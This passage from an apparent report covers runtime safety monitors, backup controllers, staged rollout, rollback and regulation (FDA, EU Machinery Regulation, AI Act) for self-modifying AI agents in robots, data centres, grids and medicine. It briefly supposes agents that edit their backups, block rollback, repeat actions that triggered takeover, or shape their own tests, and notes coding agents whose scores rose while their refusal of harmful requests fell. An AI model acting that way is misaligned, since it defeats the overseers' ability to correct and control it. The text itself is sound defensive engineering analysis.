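A robot that has not hit anything may already be unable to avoid a collision, so checking only its current state is not enough. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The switching rule permits an action only if a safe stop will still be available afterwards, so the backup can always stop the robot safely when the monitor blocks the next action. This holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, the monitor's predictions are accurate, and nobody moves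 in a way the monitor does not account for.

The operator also has to decide when to give control back to the agent. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the flight path is clear. A modified agent might immediately repeat the action that caused the takeover, so it's safer to keep the backup in control until a person has looked at the log.

Operators may switch off a monitor that interferes too often. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then set the system to act later than an alert pilot would. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. A warehouse supervisor with late orders could be just as tempted to switch off a monitor that interrupts work.

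The backup also has to differ from the agent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that duplicate controllers can share design faults, particularly if they use machine learning. When Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues injected faults while testing a Simplex design for mobile robots, the backup kept the system safe (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). As with the emergency stop in a test cell, such results hold only if the agent cannot edit the backup.

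### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

Sudden switches to full braking can wear out a machine and alarm the people near it. An action filter instead makes the smallest correction that keeps the system safe. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the standard form:

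choose the *u* closest to the agent's action, such that ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *B*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*)

Here *x* is the state of the system, such as its position and speed, *f*(*x*) is how the state changes without any action, and *B*(*x*)*u* is how the action changes it. The left side is therefore the rate at which *h* changes. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when the system is far from the edge and more slowly when it is near.

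Suppose the robot drives straight at a stationary picker, and *h* is the distance left before it enters a safety margin around the picker. Driving at speed *v* reduces *h* by *v* metres each second, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *αh*. If *α* is 1.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 3 m/s with two metres left and up to 1.5 m/s with one metre left. In theory, a robot that obeys this limit never enters the margin.

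The guarantee holds only if the machine starts in a safe state, its sensors are accurate, the model is correct, and the machine can take at least one action that satisfies the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that a filter may have no solution if the safety rule requires more than the motors or brakes can deliver.

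The picker example has a fault of this kind, because it assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If its brakes slow it by only 2 m/s each second, the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop from 3 m/s. The filter starts to slow it with two metres left, so it enters the margin by 25 centimetres. A parent that never exceeded 2 m/s would not have revealed the problem, since it needs one metre to stop and the filter gives it 1.33.

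A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from finishing its task. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases where the filter's corrections create an unintended resting point or an endless cycle, so the robot might stop in front of an obstacle and never go around it.

Engineers flew a related filter on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI pilots had flown earlier. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, blended the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

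command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

The weight *λ* is near 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 test scenarios over five flights and tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The aircraft completed all 14 scenarios and stayed inside its permitted airspace.

It did exceed the acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because the filter's model of the controls was too simple. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit. These are small faults, and the pilot was trying to cause them. But no AI was flying in these tests, and a learned pilot might push against the limits in ways a human would not.

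A filter that works well can hide a bad agent. Zhou and colleagues want the log to record both the action the agent proposed and the one the machine carried out. If a new version needs 40 corrections an hour and its parent needed two, the robot's driving may look the same, but its safety now depends much more on the filter. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the count without making the agent safer.

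### A faster robot with an old monitor

Hobbs and colleagues argue that engineers do not have to verify a runtime assurance system again when the main controller changes, which would be very useful for an agent that changes every night. Their claim holds if the monitor and backup can handle every action that any version might take, but many practical monitors rely on a measurement of one version.

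A robot's stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act, and *a* is how quickly they slow it. Suppose the parent drives at 2 m/s, the delay is half a second, and the brakes slow it by 2 m/s². It travels one metre during the delay and another while braking. Engineers therefore set the monitor to brake when a person is 2.5 metres away, which leaves half a metre to spare.

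The agent then finds that it can fetch more boxes at 3 m/s. The robot now needs 3.75 metres to stop, because it travels 1.5 metres during the delay and 2.25 metres while braking. The monitor and the brakes both work exactly as they did in their tests, but the monitor still triggers at 2.5 metres, so the robot hits the person at about 2.2 m/s, which is faster than the parent ever drove.

Changes that leave the speed alone can have the same effect:

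| Version | Speed | Delay | Braking | Stopping distance | Result with a 2.5-metre trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 2.0 m | Stops 0.5 m short |
| Drives faster | 3 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 3.75 m | Needs 1.25 m more |
| Carries heavier loads | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 3.0 m | Needs 0.5 m more |
| Slows the shared computer | 2 m/s | 0.8 s | 2 m/s² | 2.6 m | Needs 0.1 m more |

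A better monitor would calculate the trigger distance from the robot's actual speed. This would account for the faster version, but not for the heavier loads unless the monitor also measured braking. Engineers can't always move the trigger further out, either. If the sensors detect people reliably only within 3.5 metres, and the robot should stop half a metre short, it has three metres in which to stop. The formula then gives a top speed of about 2.6 m/s.

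Engineers therefore have to retest the agent, monitor and backup together after any change that could affect speed, delay, braking or sensing. Testing only with the agent in control may not be enough, because a well-behaved agent might never trigger the backup. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022), a plan for a hypothetical flight test, includes runs in which a scripted controller replaces the neural network so that engineers can test the safety system. In the warehouse, a script could drive the robot, carrying its heaviest load, toward a padded dummy at the new top speed. If the robot stops in time, engineers can repeat the test with the agent in control.

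### Cooling systems and power grids

A warehouse robot can brake to a stop if its new controller fails, but a data centre has to keep cooling its servers, so it needs a backup controller to take over. The backup is usually the older automatic controller, which wastes some energy but has kept the building within its limits for years.

Google introduced its learning-based cooling controller in stages. In 2016 its AI company DeepMind trained neural networks on sensor records to predict how settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers would affect energy use. Other networks simulated temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within operating limits. At first the system only advised the operators, who made the changes themselves.

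In 2018 Google let the system apply its own settings. Every five minutes, it chose the actions that should use the least energy within a list of safety limits, and discarded any whose results it could not predict with confidence. The data centre's local control system then checked the actions against a separate list of safety limits. Operators could turn off AI control at any time and return to the ordinary rules. Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller energy savings for more safety. DeepMind reported that the savings grew from about 12% to about 30% in the first months.

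In 2025 Xianyuan Zhan and colleagues reported deploying a controller trained on past operating records, because they had no reliable simulator of the server room. It ran the air-cooling units of a large commercial data centre, cut the energy used for cooling by 14% to 21%, and broke no safety or operating limit in 2,000 hours of experiments. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one violation every four weeks. People trained both this controller and Google's, so the results support the staged approach but don't show that it works for an agent that rewrites itself.

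A backup has more time in a server room than on a robot because heat builds up slowly, but the switching rule is the same. Suppose the servers must stay below 27°C, the backup needs four minutes to stop a rise in temperature, and the room can warm by half a degree per minute. The backup has to take over by 25°C. If a modified agent saves energy by turning off more chillers, and the room can now warm by one degree per minute, the backup has to take over by 23°C, because the old trigger would let the room reach 29°C.

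Power grids leave less room for experiments, and much of the published work on grid controllers that learn has used simulation. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents manage a simulated grid, for example by changing how lines connect at a substation. A bad choice can overload one line after another until the simulated grid blacks out. In a 2021 version, agents also had to warn a human operator when they expected trouble they might not be able to handle, and they lost points for poor warnings. Good warnings are useful when an agent acts as an adviser, because an operator who has to check every suggestion may not have time for the dangerous ones.

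Operators could next give the agent control of equipment that the grid can lose without disruption. They already plan for the sudden failure of any single large power station or line. An agent that controls one 10-megawatt battery can do much less damage than such a failure, even if it charges the battery when it should discharge it. But if 100 such batteries run the same agent and receive the same faulty update, the grid could lose 1,000 megawatts at once. Limits on each copy are therefore not enough if all the copies can change on the same day.

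### How large the first group should be

Gradual rollout gives a new version to a small group first and adds more machines if nothing goes wrong. The expected harm before anyone stops the rollout is

expected harm = *p* × *n* × *d* × *c*

where *p* is the chance that one machine fails in a day, *n* is the number of machines, *d* is the number of days before people stop the rollout, and *c* is the harm from one failure. Engineers don't know *p* for a new version, but they can choose *n*, and good monitoring reduces *d*.

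The table compares releasing to 10,000 machines at once with releasing to a first group of ten. It assumes that failures are independent and that someone notices each one.

| Chance of failure per machine per day | Expected failures on the first day with 10,000 machines | Chance that ten machines reveal the fault in one day | Chance that they reveal it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
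| 10% | 1,000 | 65% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1% | 3% |

Ten machines are enough to reveal the faults that would bring down a whole fleet in a day. A fault that strikes one machine in 10,000 probably won't appear among them, so the group has to grow in steps, with enough time at each step for rarer faults to appear. The operator of the warehouse robots might accept missing such a fault if it makes a robot drop a carton, but not if it makes a robot break someone's arm.

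Adding machines doesn't reveal slow faults any sooner. If a faster arm movement wears out a bearing in three months, none of 1,000 robots will have failed that way after four weeks. An agent that controls cooling, released in January, may not face a heatwave until July. Engineers can look for early signs of wear, such as a rising bearing temperature, or simulate a heatwave by running heaters in an empty server room.

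The first group also has to resemble the rest. Ten robots in the quietest warehouse provide little evidence about the busiest one, so after a cautious start, the next group should include difficult sites.

People should write the stopping rules before the release, when they have no results to explain away. One injury should stop the rollout. For milder events, the rule must allow for chance. Suppose the backup takes over from the parent an average of twice a day across all ten robots. If the takeovers are independent, the parent would have six or more on about one day in 60, so pausing the new version at six takeovers in a day would cause few false alarms. An automatic pause is best, because a fault overnight may do hours of damage before someone reads the alert.

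Changing the agent would restart the count, as in the Utah prescribing pilots, so the first group should run one frozen version throughout.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike makes software that monitors companies' computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty update to Windows computers. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then more than eight million devices had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Although no AI agent wrote the update, the outage shows what happens when the same fault reaches every machine at once.

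According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new program code first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was a data file with new attack patterns, which the company classed as configuration and did not release in stages. An operator of self-modified agents could make the same mistake by staging changes to an agent's code but sending changes to its memory or skills straight to every machine.

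CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company added a type of pattern with 21 input fields to a program that supplied only 20. The early patterns accepted anything in the last field, so the program never read it, and a stress test and four live releases all succeeded. One of the patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value in field 21. The program tried to read the missing value and, because it ran inside the Windows kernel, crashed the whole computer. The tool that checked new files had missed the problem because it was also built for 21 inputs.

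When the company released the file, it relied on the March stress test, the checking tool and the success of the earlier releases. None of that evidence covered a pattern that used the last field.

The fault was close to the case in the top row of the table above, since affected computers crashed soon after loading the file. A first group of ten computers would probably have caught it within minutes. CrowdStrike itself found that each such update "should be deployed in a staged rollout".

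CrowdStrike has since added the missing check to the program and tests every field with specific values. New pattern files now go to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with pauses to check for crashes. By July 2025, its software could also detect repeated crashes on a computer and put it into a safe mode, and customers could set slower schedules for critical machines or keep them on a chosen version (CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, 2025). Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes a programme that requires participating security companies to release updates gradually and monitor the results. CrowdStrike didn't publish how many faulty files the new stages had caught, so it's hard to judge how well they work.

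Customers who delay updates, however, will be later to recognise the newest attacks, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* notes. A hospital could reasonably wait a few hours before installing a routine update and install an urgent one sooner, but even an urgent update can run on ten machines for ten minutes first.

### When going back works

CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file in 78 minutes, but computers that crashed while starting up often could not download the correction, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online. Microsoft has since added a way to send repairs to PCs that cannot start. A rollback must work even when the new version has failed, so the program that restores an agent should be separate from it.

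To roll back an update, the operator needs a complete copy of the earlier version, including its code, weights, memory, skills and settings. The copy should also record the outside tools and models the agent used, its sensor calibration, and the monitor and backup controller that engineers tested with it. A robot with its old driving code and its new memory file is a third version that nobody has tested. The operator can be sure the copy is complete only by restoring it on a spare machine and running the tests again.

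Rollback works well when the fault has affected only the software and the old version still suits its surroundings. For example, if a cooling agent wastes electricity for an hour but keeps the temperature in range, the operator can restore the earlier version, and the only loss is the electricity.

Rollback works less well if the new version has changed shared data. Suppose a hospital agent converts stored drug doses from milligrams to micrograms and updates its own code to match. If the hospital restores only the code, the old version will read 5,000 micrograms as 5,000 milligrams. Restoring the old database as well would delete every prescription written since the change. The hospital can avoid this choice by keeping the old records alongside the new ones until the rollout is over.

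Other systems may also depend on the change. In *The Elastic Electronic Health Record*, Uptegraft, Black and colleagues (2025) explain that editing one form in a hospital's record system can affect note templates, orders, alerts and patient registries. They propose that an AI should supply written steps for undoing each change it recommends, and that a log should record who approved the change and why. Nobody had built or tested their system, but such steps would also be useful when people make the changes. A data centre has a similar problem if its owner adds servers because the new agent cools the rooms so well. The old controller may not cope with the extra heat.

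Restoring the old software may not make the robot safe, because the machine may have changed. Suppose the faster version of the warehouse robot has worn the brakes, so that they slow it by only 1.3 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². The operator restores the parent version, which drives at 2 m/s and passed all its tests. The robot now needs 2.54 metres to stop, but its monitor still triggers at 2.5 metres, so the approved software is no longer safe on this machine. Engineers have to inspect the robot and repeat the braking test before the old version goes back to work.

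The switch itself can also be dangerous. The new version may be holding a carton in a way the old one cannot handle, or may have closed a valve that the old one treats as open. The backup controller should first bring the machine to a state that both versions can handle, such as parked and empty.

Restoring a backup copy cannot undo an injury, so operators should identify the irreversible steps before a release and leave them until last. For example, a warehouse can run its new robots for a month before selling the old ones, and a data centre can keep its old cooling controls until the new ones have run through a summer.

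## Legal approval of systems that change after approval

A regulator usually approves a product by examining one version of it. The approval covers every copy the maker sells because the copies are all the same. Self-modified agents don't fit this arrangement. If the insulin agent from the hospital ward passed review in March and has rewritten its dosing code 40 times since, the approval is for a version the hospital no longer uses.

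Regulators could examine every significant change before it reaches users, as EU law requires for medical software. According to RAPS, a professional society for medical regulation specialists, a maker needs a new conformity assessment (a formal check that a product meets the legal requirements) before it sells a significantly changed version. A hospital that builds its own machine learning device has the same duty before using it on patients. This keeps the approval current, but an agent that changed significantly every night would need 365 assessments a year.

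Regulators could instead approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does, or limit what a system may change about itself, as the EU does for machines. Freezing the product would avoid the problem. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, note that evidence about a locked model is easier to interpret, but that a model may need updates to stay accurate as patients and equipment change.

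### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A maker submits a predetermined change control plan together with its device, and the FDA reviews both. The maker can then release any change the plan covers without applying again. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued a new version in August 2025. The new version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. For the insulin agent, they might look like this:

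| Part | What the maker writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The changes it plans to make | Adjust the after-meal dose by up to 10% in either direction |
| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and release each change | Which patient records to use, what score counts as a pass, and which ward gets the update first |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | Fewer high readings after meals, but perhaps more low ones overnight |

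The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out. But the FDA still has to review changes outside an authorised plan, as Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*. The guidance also covers labelling, quality control and when a change still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

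### How Fibresolve got its second version

Fibresolve is a program that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, in chest CT scans. Doctors struggle to tell this disease from more than 200 related ones, and some patients need a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024, along with a change control plan. That plan has two parts instead of the three in the later guidance. One specifies the permitted changes, and the other sets out how the maker, Imvaria, must develop and test them.

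*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under this plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is how much air the patient can breathe out after a full breath. Version 1 remains in service as a fallback for when this information is missing.

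The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. Version 2 had to perform significantly better than two fixed minimums. The results also had to show that it was not ten or more percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | 30% |
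| Other patients whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | 80% |

Version 2 passed. The 95% confidence intervals included losses of at most 1.2 points on the first measure and 0.5 points on the second.

In practice, the fixed minimums were stricter than the ten-point margin. A version has to identify at least 33 of the 83 patients to show at the usual 5% level that its true rate is above 30%, and version 1 had identified 34. If Imvaria keeps these minimums for later versions, they will also stop small losses from adding up over many updates.

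Version 2 may be no more accurate than its parent. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 corrected eight mistakes and made two new ones. By the exact McNemar test, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the versions were equally accurate. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also call the improvement modest and not statistically significant. The plan required only evidence that the new version was not much worse.

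The evidence has other limits. The 300 patients came from version 1's original study, and their cases date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how version 2 performs on today's patients. A pass would also become less convincing with each further version tested on the same patients, as with any reused test set. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. Imvaria staff were among the paper's authors.

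### Why a plan cannot cover open-ended self-modification

Imvaria could describe its change in advance because people had chosen it. When an agent finds its own improvements, its maker can't list them in advance or write a useful assessment of their impact. A plan that allowed any change that passed the tests would leave the FDA relying on those tests to catch every possible kind of harm. Tests can easily miss one, as they did when coding agents improved their scores while losing their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

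A narrower plan could still allow some self-modification. The insulin agent could search every night for the best after-meal dose within the approved 10% range, much as the University of Virginia's software adjusted people's treatment settings every two weeks. If the agent found that data from a fitness watch would improve its doses, it could propose using that data, but the maker would have to ask the FDA before making the change for patients.

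Even a good plan may leave it unclear who is responsible for a failure. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for surgical devices whose instrument and software come from different companies. A self-modified device might involve a third company, the supplier of the coding agent. The paper proposes monthly performance reports and automatic shutdown triggers for the riskiest surgical systems, partly because surgeons have no time to correct a wrong recommendation during an operation.

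### The EU's rules for machines that change themselves

Most of the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Makers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess the six categories listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Two of these involve machine learning. One covers safety components that rely on machine learning to protect people and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour. The other covers machines with such a system built in, and the outside body then assesses only that system.

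For example, an outside body would have to assess a self-evolving camera program that stops the warehouse robot when it sees a person. It would not have to assess the code that sets the robot's speed, because that code has no safety function. But a faster robot can hit someone even if the camera program works as before. The maker still has to assess the whole machine, so it is up to the maker to notice this problem.

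The regulation requires self-evolving machines to keep records as well as stay within a defined task and movement space. A machine must log each new version of its safety software and keep that log for five years after the upload. If the software changed every night, the log would hold about 1,800 versions. The machine must also keep data on its software's safety decisions for a year, collect evidence of any change to its software, and be able to show which safety-critical software it is running. With these records, investigators could find out which version was running when someone was hurt.

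The regulation also requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe, but it does not specify how. Rolling back to an earlier version is one way, but only if the agent can't block the rollback and the earlier version is still safe.

A change made after sale is a "substantial modification" if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's legal duties. If the warehouse's own coding agent makes the robot faster, and the robot then needs an extra scanner connected to its safety controls, the warehouse would probably become the legal manufacturer of the modified robot. If the original maker had planned for the robot to change its own speed, the change might not count as a substantial modification, but the first assessment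 would have to cover every speed the robot might choose.

### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers any system whose behaviour comes from machine learning, even if its weights do not change after sale. Its main reason is that a trained network can behave unpredictably whether or not it is still learning. Intertek sells testing and certification for such systems, so it would benefit from the broad reading.

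The narrow reading covers only systems that keep changing in use. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* supports this reading because it treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. The regulation would hardly need to mention both if every trained model were self-evolving. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also describes an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" implies that some AI systems do not.

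The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad one has some support in the regulation's purpose. The regulation requires outside assessment partly because it is unclear how to assess the risks of a new technology, and that uncertainty applies to frozen networks too. The European Commission was preparing guidance on the regulation, and Baker McKenzie expected the guidance in 2026.

A safety program that rewrites itself in the warehouse would probably count under either reading. The dispute matters more if an agent rewrites the program in the maker's laboratory and the maker sells a copy that no longer changes. Under the narrow reading, the maker might be able to carry out its own assessment of that copy, even if no engineer had read the code.

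### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems and changed the rules for testing them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Every EU country must have access to a working national regulatory sandbox, its own or a joint one |
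| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses that the Act lists, including some in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Matching requirements for AI in machines, under the Machinery Regulation |
| 2 August 2030 | Requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

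Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification (an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or purpose). For a system that keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial if the maker specified and documented them for the first assessment. Like the FDA's plans, this rule suits an agent that tunes a known setting better than one that invents its own changes.

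Most systems on the market before the requirements begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that modifies itself every night could end its own exemption without anyone noticing. The exemption also gives a maker a reason to keep an old design, even if a new one would be safer.

The amendments also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add equivalent ones to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. An article in Social Europe calls the move concerning, because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and workers could die if it fails. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with workplace accidents and illness, notes that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply, although the regulation has no harmonised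 AI standards yet. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards in the meantime. The article's concern is hard to judge until the Commission writes the new requirements, but machines sold between January 2027 and August 2028 may not have to meet them.

A maker can test a high-risk system on real users before selling it, inside or outside a regulatory sandbox. The amendments extended permission for tests outside sandboxes to medical devices and several other regulated products. For machines, cars and aircraft, each country can decide whether to allow such tests under its own framework.

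All these tests outside sandboxes need a plan and qualified supervision. For medical devices, people must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The new article on machines, cars and aircraft does not require this, perhaps because nobody can reverse a collision. Countries that allow such tests will therefore need to ensure that a backup can act before harm occurs.

### UN rules for automated cars

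The Machinery Regulation does not cover cars. Many countries, including EU members and Japan, approve vehicles under UN regulations, while US makers certify their own vehicles. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without constant supervision by the driver. A maker may use simulation as evidence, particularly for situations that are hard to stage on a track, but must show that the simulator is valid for those situations by comparing its results with those of physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation requires.

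UN Regulation 156 covers software updates to vehicles. The authorities first check the manufacturer's process for managing updates. The manufacturer must then determine whether each update affects anything the authorities have approved. If it does, the authorities may have to extend the approval or issue a new one before the manufacturer releases the update. If an update fails or stops partway through, the vehicle must be able to restore the earlier software or enter a safe state.

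These rules let a maker correct a spelling mistake on the dashboard without a new approval, but they would be slow for an agent that rewrites its driving code every night. The restoration rule also covers only failed installations, so an update that installs correctly but makes the car worse at detecting cyclists would not trigger it.

In January 2026 a UN working group agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving in general. The draft combines tests with audits of how the maker manages safety, and requires evidence that any simulator used is credible.

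### Delay and self-assessment

These rules can keep a safer version from the people it would help. Intertek (2025) acknowledges that outside assessment of AI in machines adds complexity, time and cost. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that under earlier rules, an improvement like Fibresolve's could have taken years to reach patients. If its measured gain is real, version 2 identifies nearly four more of every 100 patients with the disease, and during a year's delay the earlier version would miss those patients. But the gain may be due to chance, and nobody could have known its size before the test.

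Change control plans reduce the delay by letting makers judge their own updates. Imvaria developed version 2, and its staff helped test it and write up the results. The FDA had approved the method and the pass marks beforehand, which made it harder for the company to choose a convenient test afterwards. Imvaria also published enough detail for outsiders to work out that version 2 made two new mistakes, but a less open company might report only that its update had passed.

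A self-modifying agent makes this conflict of interest worse if it also helps run the tests. An outside body could hold the hidden test cases and tell the maker only whether a candidate passed, as with the acceptance gates described earlier. This check might take hours instead of months, but it would work only for harms that the cases test for. Someone would also have to pay for new cases, and tests on real machines would still take time.

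Regulators could also treat changes that reduce a system's authority differently from changes that expand it. An operator who finds a fault in the warehouse robot should be able to slow it down at once, but should have to wait for review before making it faster. The Utah prescribing pilots, for example, give the AI more independence only after doctors have reviewed a set number of its decisions. Restrictions still need some testing, because a self-driving car that stops more readily may stop in a fast lane.
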